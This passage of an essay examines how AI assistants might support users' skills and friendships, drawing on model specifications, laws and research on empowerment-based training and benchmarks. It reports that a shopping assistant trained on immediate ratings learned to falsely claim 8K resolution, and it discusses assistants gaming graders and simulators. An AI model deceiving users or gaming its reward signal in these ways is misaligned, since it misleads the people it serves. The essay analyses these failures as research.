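OpenAI's examples make the rule narrower still. When a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, the approved answer is sympathetic and offers to talk about whatever the user likes, but doesn't suggest calling anyone. In the disapproved answer, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user. VanderWeele and Teubner, who want assistants to direct people to friends and family more often, would probably find the approved answer too timid. The example for a user who wants to stop talking to all their friends is closer to what they want, because the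 assistant suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else the user trusts.

None of this would have helped the newcomer much. She may have used her assistant only for reference, never for company, and she may want to see her friends as much as before. "Connection to the wider world" could be stretched to cover suggesting that she ask a colleague about a failing test, but the section's examples are all about feelings and relationships, not practical questions that happen to replace a conversation.

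### Agency and care in the newest version

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, and need to understand people's intentions and values to handle them. Two of the values, human agency and care, relate directly to wellbeing.

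According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency if it leaves people better able to understand things, make choices and act on their own. It acts with care if it considers the situation of "those affected", respects relevant social and professional norms, and produces dependable work.

The definition of agency is closer to the capability approach than the older language about customizing a tool is. An assistant that repaired every fault in the newcomer's programs would satisfy her requests without strengthening her ability to act for herself. But OpenAI added its guidance on supporting agency as a default, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that users and developers can change most such rules. If she asked only for the repair, the assistant could give her just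 that. This seems right for someone who must ship a program by five o'clock, but less obviously right if it continues for a whole year.

"Those affected" could include the newcomer's old friend, who appears in the assistant's records only when the newcomer mentions their friendship. A definition this short can't settle the harder question of how much weight the friend's interests get when they conflict with the user's.

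The new version also includes a passage about what people would want on reflection, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI doesn't want the model to follow instructions too literally or aim for immediate approval, but it also doesn't want the model to privately decide what someone "really" wants and act on that. So the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

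This is a sensible use of reflective endorsement. The assistant can treat a prediction about what a person would endorse as a reason to ask her something, but not as authority to answer for her. This avoids the worst danger of aiming at informed preferences, which is that somebody else has to work out what they are. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that OpenAI wants the model to warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

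Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these. Most people have been glad they waited until morning, so a question from the assistant is little trouble and often welcome. It is much harder to know what to ask someone who has spent three years thinking about leaving her husband. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, apparently for stylistic reasons. Overall, though, he considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

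The relational guidance is firmer for teenagers, and even Mill exempted children from his argument against paternalism. Under principles OpenAI added in December 2025, the model should encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents, guardians, or other trusted adults or professionals when there are credible risks, and should make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. Including adults other than parents is wise, since a boy whose father hits him can turn to a teacher. OpenAI says an August 2026 update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teens.

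### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanations, which Claude is supposed to apply with judgment, than on ranked rules. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Things are different if she has said she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

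The constitution applies the same idea to emotional support. Claude can support someone while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. Anthropic describes fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It bases both judgments on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, and does not offer a theory of wellbeing.

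This approach has an advantage for the newcomer, because one standard covers both her friends and her debugging. If she had told Claude in January that she wanted to become a good programmer, Claude would have had a reason under the constitution to explain faults to her as well as fix them. Even if she hadn't, Claude might reasonably have inferred that she wanted to learn, since junior programmers usually do.

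The word "would" is difficult because she hasn't reflected yet, so Claude has to guess the result, partly from the wishes of people like her. A user who took up programming only to pay the rent might find the explanations tiresome. OpenAI's warning against treating a prediction as a decision would be useful here too. Anthropic's appeal to common wisdom also works better for extreme cases than for ordinary life. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to turn a woman against her family, but people from different families disagree about how often she should visit.

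### Laws that mention relationships

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant could fall under the definition even if its maker never advertises it as a companion, and three quarters of the people in Sahandi and Banks's survey had chosen such an assistant as their companion.

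The law's duties are narrower than its definition might suggest. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A company could do all of this while its adult users gradually stopped spending time with other people. The law defines these products by the relationships they offer but doesn't regulate their effect on users' other relationships.

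China's Cyberspace Administration went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Under the draft, providers may not design services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. They also may not offer services that damage people's relationships with one another, and they must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

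The draft names displacement directly, but a rule about design goals depends on what a company intends. Ana's nine friends stopped asking her for favours because their assistants were good at explaining tax forms, and nobody had designed the assistants to silence them. The companies would have complied with the rule while she lost all 18 of her monthly conversations. The ban on services that damage relationships depends on effects, so it could cover Ana's case, but it could also wrongly cover helping a woman leave a violent husband. Whoever enforces such a rule has to decide which relationships deserve protection, and Koralus's worry about central control of people's choices applies to a government as much as to a company.

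### Letting users or communities write the target

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose that users should define their own idea of flourishing. The user would then be the one to set a relational target. The newcomer might write in January that she wants to keep up with her old friend and learn to debug. If she hadn't mentioned the friend by April, her assistant could point that out without imposing anyone else's view of the good life.

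This is the most attractive way to combine the two conceptions, but it relies on people writing something, and many users never change a setting. For them, the assistant would follow its maker's default, so the company would still be choosing the target. People may also write down only what they think they can have. The widower might leave out visitors because he has given up expecting any. An assistant could help by asking what he used to enjoy, as long as it accepted his answer.

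Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green start with a group of people rather than a single user. Their *6-Pack of Care* builds on Joan Tronto's care ethics, in which caring begins with noticing what others need and includes finding out whether the help worked for them. They favour small, local AI systems, each serving one community on terms its members set.

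A design like this could address a loss that no private assistant can detect. If Ana and her nine friends shared an assistant for arranging favours and dinners, it could notice that none of them had asked another for anything since March, and tell all ten. They could then decide together whether they minded. The Model Spec and the constitution mostly govern what an assistant does for one person at a time, so they offer no equivalent.

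Communities can also be oppressive. A village assistant that looked after local relationships might pressure a young man who wanted to leave. He would need help that his neighbours couldn't see, which a private assistant provides. Shared assistants therefore seem better suited to groups that people can easily join and leave, such as running clubs, than to families.

A mental-health tool built along relational lines would strengthen a person's ties to other people rather than simulate those ties. It might help a man with depression work out how to tell his brother, and ask a week later how the talk went, but it wouldn't play an affectionate brother every evening. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because rehearsing a difficult conversation involves some simulation, but a rehearsal has a purpose outside the tool. Someone with no brother or friends needs other help first, such as finding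 a group to join, and may need company in the meantime.

### A message that ends a friendship

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to write a message telling Ruth, a friend since school, that she no longer wants to be friends. Nadia gives no reason.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should normally write the message Nadia asks for, since no rule forbids it. The Spec tells the assistant not to make her decisions for her, though a very literal reader might object that ending a friendship weakens her connection to the wider world, which a root rule in the same section tells the assistant to support. OpenAI adds that the model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict, which here would mean refusing to write the message and so interfering with a decision that is plainly Nadia's. The examples instead leave such decisions to the user. When a user asks whether to break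 up with someone, the approved answer begins by saying that only the user can decide.

Nadia hasn't asked whether she should end the friendship. The newer Model Spec would let the assistant raise something she may have overlooked, as with the angry email, as long as it left the decision to her. Anthropic's constitution would also lead Claude to respect her choice, though Claude would be more concerned if she had said that Claude was the only one she could talk to now.

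The table gives the most plausible reading of each text or proposal. None of them deals with this exact request.

| Text or proposal | Likely answer to Nadia | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Write the message | Whether to raise doubts she hasn't expressed |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Write it, perhaps with a question that helps her reflect | When a question becomes pressure |
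| Anthropic's constitution | Write it, and show more concern if she seems isolated | How much evidence of isolation is enough |
| California's law | No rule applies to the message | Any effect on her friendships |
| China's draft rules | Probably write it, though a broad reading could forbid it | When helping someone leave a relationship counts as damaging it |
| *Positive Alignment* | Write it, after a reminder if she has listed old friends among her goals | What to do if she has listed nothing |
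| *6-Pack of Care* | Consider what Ruth needs too, and perhaps suggest that they talk | What happens if Nadia says no |

Small changes to Nadia's request would affect the response more than the choice of text would. If she had written that she was giving up on all her friends because none of them understood her, both companies' documents would favour encouraging her to talk to someone. If she wanted an agent to send the message as well as write it, the agent should take extra care, because a sent message is hard to take back. The rule about controlling such side effects used to be at root level, but according to Mowshowitz the October 2026 version makes it a user-level default, so Nadia could explicitly tell the agent to skip the precautions.

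Nadia might also ask the assistant to tell Ruth, falsely, that Nadia is moving to Canada. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead third parties by default, but this too is a user-level rule, so an explicit instruction can override it. Ruth therefore gets less protection than Nadia does, even though the friendship belongs to both of them. A relational conception counts Ruth's loss. It would be reasonable to specify that the message at least not be cruel or false, but much less reasonable to let Ruth's wish to stay friends decide whether Nadia gets help.

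The best answer is probably to write a kind, clear message and then add one short offer, such as help with a milder version that leaves room to reconcile. Putting the draft first shows that the assistant's help isn't conditional. If Ruth has been stealing from her, Nadia can easily ignore the offer, but a series of questions about whether she had thought it through would be hard to bear.

### Who sets the defaults, and how to opt out

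OpenAI and Anthropic write these documents, and users don't vote on them. However, OpenAI reports that it changed parts of the Model Spec in 2025 after gathering public input, and Constantin notes that the company has asked people where they disagree with the balance in the newest version. OpenAI has also placed the text in the public domain, so anyone can adapt it. These steps partly answer Sen's objection to experts fixing a list of capabilities, but the company still decides which comments to accept.

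Developers come next, and their instructions outrank the user's. A firm that runs a homework service could have the model give only hints, and a pupil couldn't change that. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict people too much will lose customers to competitors. That may work for an adult choosing a recipe app, but it works less well for employees or pupils whose company or school chose the assistant for them.

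How easily a user can opt out should depend on what she is opting out of. Rules against claiming to miss her or belittling her friends limit what the assistant does to her, and she loses very little if she can't switch them off. Suggestions that she call someone should be easy to stop, because they rest on a guess about what is good for her, and that guess is wrong for the retired sailor who prefers his boat. OpenAI's root rule seems to allow this, because an assistant can support someone's connection to the world without ever mentioning it.

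A specification also needs to cover how long an opt-out lasts. The October 2026 Model Spec has new rules on memory, which Cornelißen (2026) describes for businesses that use ChatGPT in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Under one of them, the model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is. If Nadia says "no advice, please" about Ruth, that covers Ruth's message and perhaps nothing else. This suits someone who is upset for an evening, but the sailor would have to say that his opt-out is permanent, and an assistant that forgot it would irritate him every few weeks.

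### What the assistant would have to know

The assistant needs to know about Nadia's other friendships to tell whether she is ending one of twenty or her last one. A more demanding relational target requires the assistant to see more of a person's life.

| What a designer might ask of the assistant | What it would need to know |
|---|---|
| Never disparage the user's friends or pretend to miss her | Nothing about her social life |
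| Respond with care when she says she is giving up on people | The current conversation |
| Notice that Ruth is the third friend she has dropped this year | Her earlier conversations |
| Notice that she sees friends half as often as last year | Her calendar, messages or location |
| Notice that her friends have stopped asking her for favours | Other people's messages or use of their assistants |

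The first two rows involve almost no loss of privacy, and the published specifications are strongest there. The newcomer's case needs at least the fourth row, and Ana's needs the fifth. Agents that connect to a user's email and calendar already have access to some of this information, but people grant that access for tasks such as rearranging a meeting and may not expect the agent to comment on their social lives.

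OpenAI's memory rules would restrict such use. According to Cornelißen, the model shouldn't use or mention context merely because it is available, and must weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated or misunderstood information. It must also distinguish what the user has told it from what it has inferred. For example, an emptier calendar might mean the newcomer is lonely, or that she now makes plans by phone. If users ask how the model used information about them, it should answer fully and accurately.

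The rules also require "contextual integrity", meaning that information suited to one setting may not belong in another. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. Similarly, if Nadia had once told her assistant that she envied Ruth's marriage, it should leave that out of the message to Ruth.

Ruth's own privacy is harder to protect, because she never agreed to appear in Nadia's assistant's memory. Cornelißen advises teams at work to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory. But an assistant that tracked someone's friendships would have to record who her friends are, how often they ring and perhaps why they quarrelled. Friends who knew this might be more guarded with each other, even though the target is meant to protect friendship.

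The assistant could less intrusively ask the user from time to time which friendships and skills she wants to keep. She would decide what to tell it, and it wouldn't need to read her messages. The question might have helped the newcomer notice by April that she hadn't rung her old friend since February. Ana would learn less from it, since she could say that her friends had gone quiet but not that they had all started asking their assistants.

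## Training an assistant toward either target

If a company wants its assistant to ask the newcomer which friendships and skills she hopes to keep, it has to reward that question in training. Most people who ask for help would rather get an answer than a question, so scores based on immediate approval would probably discourage the assistant from asking.

### What a score for one answer leaves out

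Write x for the conversation so far and y for the assistant's answer. A reward model trained on raters' preferences gives each pair a score, r(x, y), and training adjusts the assistant to raise the average score,

J = E[r(x, y)].

The newcomer's skills and friendships depend on the whole year of questions and answers,

W(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x₃₆₅₀, y₃₆₅₀),

as well as on much that happens away from the assistant. Raising J would also raise W if each answer made its own separate contribution to her year and raters could see that contribution.

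The benefit of learning to debug, however, comes only after many responses. Suppose raters give a finished repair 9 points and a hint 7. The newcomer learns to debug once she has worked through 100 faults with hints, and the skill is worth another 1,000 points to her. A hundred repairs give her 900 points, while a hundred hints give her 700 + 1,000 = 1,700. But training compares 9 with 7 each time, so it always favours the repair. Raters couldn't correct this by examining the 37th hint more closely, because its value depends on whether the other 63 follow.

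Friendships are harder still. Ana lost half her conversations because of answers that other people's assistants gave her friends, and those answers aren't among her x's and y's.

This gap exists even if the reward model has no bias towards harm, like the roughly indifferent one Sharma and colleagues tested. It matters most when people ask about relationships, moral questions or hard decisions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for wellbeing, points out that in these cases the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that serves her best. The paper proposes that every provider offer an opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing, in which the assistant would explain its objections and let the user overrule them. This would respect people's choices, but the provider would still need something to optimize.

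### Empowerment in bits

A developer who holds a choice-centered conception could reward an assistant for widening what its user can bring about. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity from someone's actions to what she later observes. In terms of the later state of the world, S′, a person's empowerment in situation s is

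𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

A is her action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the result. Empowerment is the maximum of I over every way she might choose her actions, so it measures what she could bring about rather than what she does.

When each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results she can produce, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Eight reachable results give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and two give 1 bit. Someone with eight buttons has 0 bits if the probability of each result is the same whichever button she presses.

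Suppose that in January the newcomer can turn a broken program into any of four working versions by herself, so her empowerment is 2 bits. By December she can reach eight versions with the assistant (3 bits) but only two without it (1 bit). A developer who measured her empowerment only while the assistant was running would record a gain of one bit and miss that she had lost one bit when working alone.

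The developer could calculate both figures and reward the assistant only if neither falls. But the second figure requires an estimate of what she can do alone, and her conversations with the assistant contain little evidence of that. Empowerment also has the same problem as counting options, because a choice among three similar crime films gives more bits than a choice between a dinner and a climbing class.

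### Helping without knowing the goal

Researchers first used empowerment to build helpers that don't have to guess what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added it to a helper's ordinary reward with a weight c:

R = R_original + c · 𝔈_human.

In one simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and a helper could move the blocks. A helper that tried to infer the person's destination from all possible squares succeeded in 50% of trials, and sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The empowerment helper succeeded every time, in an average of 4.8 steps. A helper that had to choose between only two destinations, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and took an average of 2.6 steps. So empowerment is most useful when the helper has little information about what the person wants.

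Du and colleagues had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could change their commands. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they used a proxy, the spread of the craft's final positions after ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a similar copilot that didn't use the proxy. They reported that the task was easier and that they felt more in control, but the difference in control wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, which preserved the pilot's options but prevented the landing.

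Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for increasing the number or variety of states another agent could reach. In a game of tag, such helpers protected a fleeing player better than helpers that shared the player's own reward. The researchers suggest this was because the player's choices change at every step, whereas the shared reward mostly arrived when somebody caught the player. In another test, the player wanted an apple in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few places to go. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this maze.

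The same problem can arise whenever people commit to something. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, though nobody wants an assistant to discourage it. Friendship involves smaller commitments of this kind. The retired teacher plays cards every Thursday, so giving up the game would give her more ways to spend the evening. Looking further ahead might not help, because she means to go on playing.

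Myers and colleagues made the measure easier to learn from data by basing it on what people do rather than the best they could do. Their "effective empowerment" adds up, over time, the mutual information between each action and a later state. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which a simulated cook and a helper share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with this method, compared with 69 with a random helper and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The gains over a random helper were smaller in two other kitchens.

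They also proved that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. One assumption is that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, whereas real people care a great deal about a few outcomes and not at all about most. Measuring what people actually do raises another difficulty. If a man rings his mother every Sunday without fail, the choice to ring contributes 0 bits, because an action that never varies carries no information. The measure would therefore give no weight to his most dependable habits.

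### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, brought this idea to language models. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little influence over the program. An assistant should write those words and stop when she has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how probable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation for which

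−log₂ π(next i tokens | program so far) < η,

where π is the model's probability, a token is a word or part of one, and η is a threshold. With η = 4, the setting in their user study, the continuation ends before its probability falls below 1 in 16.

The method needs no ratings from people. Another language model, standing in for human programmers, wrote the training programs. On a further set of problems, a simulated programmer succeeded on average nearly three times as often with assistants trained this way as with assistants given ordinary training on the same kind of data. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model, for 15 minutes each.

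| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that people accepted fewer of Empower's suggestions in total, about 17 versus 21, but wasted less effort on bad ones. The study is small and covers only competition problems, but it shows that developers can train a language model with a signal derived from empowerment and that programmers may like the result.

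Nobody tested what the participants could do alone afterwards. An assistant that stops at decisions should leave a learner more practice than one that writes everything, but this is a guess. Empower also uses a rough upper limit on empowerment and treats whatever is predictable as unimportant. That may be right for routine code, but a friend may be glad that somebody bothered to write "Happy birthday, hope you have a lovely day", which is also highly predictable.

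### High scores without any help

An assistant can score well on empowerment and still be useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an assistant could set up a person's surroundings for three steps.

An assistant might have to choose between two situations for a user. In the first, she has a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she has eight options, or 3 bits, and three steps give her 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but she can reach one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would give her the useless board. A software company could make the same mistake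 by giving users hundreds of display settings.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure, inspired by Sen's capability approach. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C_g, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where an exponent ζ above 1 favours goals she can reach reliably. They suggest ζ = 2. Someone who could certainly reach any of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each attempt had only an even chance, she would have log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit. The useless switches would add nothing unless someone listed their positions as goals.

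This measure can also register some relational losses. "Dinner with my friends" can be one of Ana's goals, and its probability depends partly on how her friends are likely to behave. If they drift away, her power falls, even if she hasn't yet tried to invite them. But every goal has the same weight, so somebody has to decide which goals belong on the list. An AI could also game that choice, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note. Heitzig and Potham's paper is purely theoretical, and they leave estimation and testing to later work.

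### When helping one person narrows another's options

An assistant that widens its user's options can take options away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few available meeting rooms, so her colleagues can't find one.

The tests used small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had lower effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

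| What the assistant could do | Trained for user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In other grids it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him didn't help the user. Assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, perhaps because his movements got in the user's way. The comparison with a random assistant is a little odd, since a random assistant may move a box and free a trapped bystander by luck. These are simple simulations, so the percentages don't measure how often real assistants do this, but the simulations do show that an assistant can harm other people without being instructed to.

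Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals with the new assistant.

A simple sum also allows one person's gain to cancel another's loss. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least. In the simplest version, the total is

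P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summed over people.

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the score falls to about 0.68, though the total is still 4 bits. An assistant trained on P would have some reason to care about the colleagues who can't find a room, but it would need a model of what each of them could do, including people who never agreed to be modeled.

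### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Developers can delay the rating until later outcomes appear. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants this way in *RLHS*. In their simulations, a customer asks about three products, decides whether to buy one, and then finds out whether it meets her needs. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet her needs. If it does, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A customer who spends $500 on a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

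Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, training raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their average benefit score below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When the ratings came after a simulation of what followed the purchase, both satisfaction and actual benefit rose. Results were similar for restaurants and online courses, and a study with human participants supported the findings.

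Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. A simulated outcome comes from a model that isn't given the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

This is the most promising existing method for bringing later consequences into training, but a year of friendship is much harder to simulate than the purchase of a television. Liang and colleagues define a person's benefit as

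U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t = 0 to N,

where r scores her situation s and action a at time t according to her preferences θ, and γ makes later results count for less. If t counts days and γ is 0.99, what happens on day 365 has only 2.6% of the weight of what happens today. With γ = 0.999 it has 69%. A developer could make lost friendships nearly disappear from the reward by choosing the smaller number, without intending to.

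The formula also treats θ as fixed. If the newcomer gets used to having fewer friends, she may look back on the year and rate it highly, as Bob did after he became a conspiracy theorist. An assistant could therefore get good delayed ratings by lowering what people expect from their friends. Asking her in January what she wants to keep would make this harder.

Developers could also wait to see how an assistant affects people over time. In the trials of warmer and colder models, the appeal of warmth fell greatly after only a month. But developers couldn't tell from one rating at the end of a year which of 3,650 answers had helped. It would be more practical to give different versions of an assistant to large random groups, see how people are doing a year later, and keep the better version. This would help developers choose between finished assistants, but it wouldn't show them which answers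 to encourage during training.

### Grading answers against written principles

Developers can avoid the wait by rewarding conduct they expect to do good. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train assistants, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then judges which answers follow the principles, replacing much of the human rating. Laukkonen and colleagues describe one variant in which the public helps write the principles, and another in which people write a marking scheme for each prompt, recording which answer they prefer and why.

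A marking scheme for the newcomer's failing test might look like this:

| The answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | +3 |
| Explains the cause, if she has said she wants to learn | +2 |
| Mentions a colleague who might know, if she hasn't declined such suggestions | +1 |
| Lectures her about relying on AI | −3 |

The scheme can combine both conceptions, its criteria are easy to see, and it gives a score immediately. But the score depends on what the answer looks like, so an assistant could earn credit for the third item by ending every reply with "You could also ask someone on your team," a line the user would soon stop reading. Sharma and colleagues' grader also gave too much credit for polite disclaimers.

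Developers could limit this by scoring a whole series of conversations and deducting points for repeated suggestions. *MUSE* (2026) describes training a model with scores for complete dialogues, though that model plays the user, not the assistant. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that written principles are less suited to deep personalization. The retired sailor who likes being alone and the newcomer who misses her friend need different treatment, and a grader can reward that only if it has enough information to tell them apart.

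### Simulated users with friends

A simulator could include both delayed outcomes and the user's friends. The developer would create an artificial user with a job, habits and a circle of artificial friends, let the assistant help her through a simulated year, and reward the assistant based on how her life turned out. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *E2Sim*, a simulator that follows people's changing goals and activities in a shared world where actions can have delayed results. They suggest using it to train and evaluate assistants. *LifeSim* (2026) presents another long-term simulator, designed for evaluation.

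Simulated people are hard to make realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a model to write replies that another model can't distinguish from a real user's. But the newcomer never told the assistant how she spent her evenings, so a simulator could imitate her messages perfectly and still be wrong about whether she rang anyone after closing the app.

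*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) illustrates the errors to expect even on an easier problem, predicting how people will respond to recommended items. It uses a simulator's predictions as rewards in training. About 48% of the simulator's errors came from choices that were partly random or depended on circumstances it had no data on. The paper recommends treating the simulator as a useful proxy, not a reliable guide to what a person will do. The rewards are also based on engagement, which is a poor measure of wellbeing under either conception.

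An assistant in training would tend to exploit any such errors. If simulated friends always answer the phone cheerfully, it could earn a high reward by telling its user to ring them every night, even though real friends would get tired of this.

The simulation must also include the friends' assistants. If only Ana had an assistant in the simulation, training would reward it for replacing her friends. The loss to the group would appear only if all ten friends had assistants and the developer tested the new behavior in every assistant at once.

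### Richer models of values

Preference data would show that the newcomer asked her assistant because it was quicker than asking a colleague, but not what asking colleagues does for a team. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick" models of value to fill gaps like this. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, such models would represent people's practices, their roles and the norms of their institutions, as well as individual preferences.

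A thick model of the newcomer's workplace might include mentoring, in which junior programmers bring problems to senior ones, who explain how they would approach them and learn what the juniors find difficult. An assistant could then get a higher reward for helping the newcomer prepare a good question for her mentor than for making the mentor unnecessary. The reward would depend on how well the assistant's conduct fits the practice of mentoring, as judged by the people involved or by a model that has learned from them.

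An assistant can easily fake this signal if the judges look only at outward form. It could forward every failing test to a senior programmer who has no time to read it, and technically preserve the practice of mentoring. Some practices are also not worth preserving. A private assistant is an improvement for a team whose senior programmers humiliate anyone who asks a question.

Edelman and colleagues want to align institutions along with AI, which is useful here because training the assistant can't give the newcomer a mentor. The employer could set aside an hour a week for questions, and the assistant could save the interesting ones for that hour, but neither change would do much good without the other.

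### Skills are easier to reward than friendships

A developer can test whether someone has learned a skill by having them use it without the assistant. For example, an assistant could help a learner repair ten faults and then be rewarded for how many of the next three she repairs alone. In the Turkish school trial, basing the reward on exam scores would have pushed developers to look for a better tutor, while basing it on practice scores would have led them to believe they already had a good one.

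Such a reward needs limits because it would encourage an assistant to teach whatever is on the test, or to withhold a fix from someone with a five o'clock deadline so that she gets more practice. It therefore suits people who have said they want to learn, and it should be used only together with a measure of whether they got the help they needed.

No such test exists for friendship. Removing the assistant for an afternoon wouldn't show whether an old friend still cares about the newcomer, and counting calls would reward pestering him. For now, the most sensible course is to keep the relational part of the reward small and tie it to the assistant's conduct, such as mentioning the friend she said she wanted to keep and not discouraging her from seeing people. Du and colleagues' copilot also worked best with a small empowerment bonus added to the ordinary reward, and a large bonus stopped people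 from landing.

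## Evaluating an assistant against either target

Suppose a company rewards its assistant for mentioning a friend the user said she wanted to keep. To learn whether this helped her, the company would have to find out whether they are still friends. The published wellbeing tests instead grade what an assistant writes, often in reply to a single message.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to the choice-centered conception. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. The researchers tested 25 models on six behaviors that they think support agency, using 500 messages for each behavior. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages in the role of a user. The last column gives the models' average score.

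| Behavior | What the user does | What scores well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for the most important missing fact | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | Accepting the value and working with it | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a long paragraph containing one false claim | Pointing out the mistake unasked | 40% |
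| Defer important decisions | Asks it to make a major life decision for her | Leaving the decision to her | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping her work it out | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks it to be her boyfriend or financial adviser, for example | Declining and explaining its limits | 33% |

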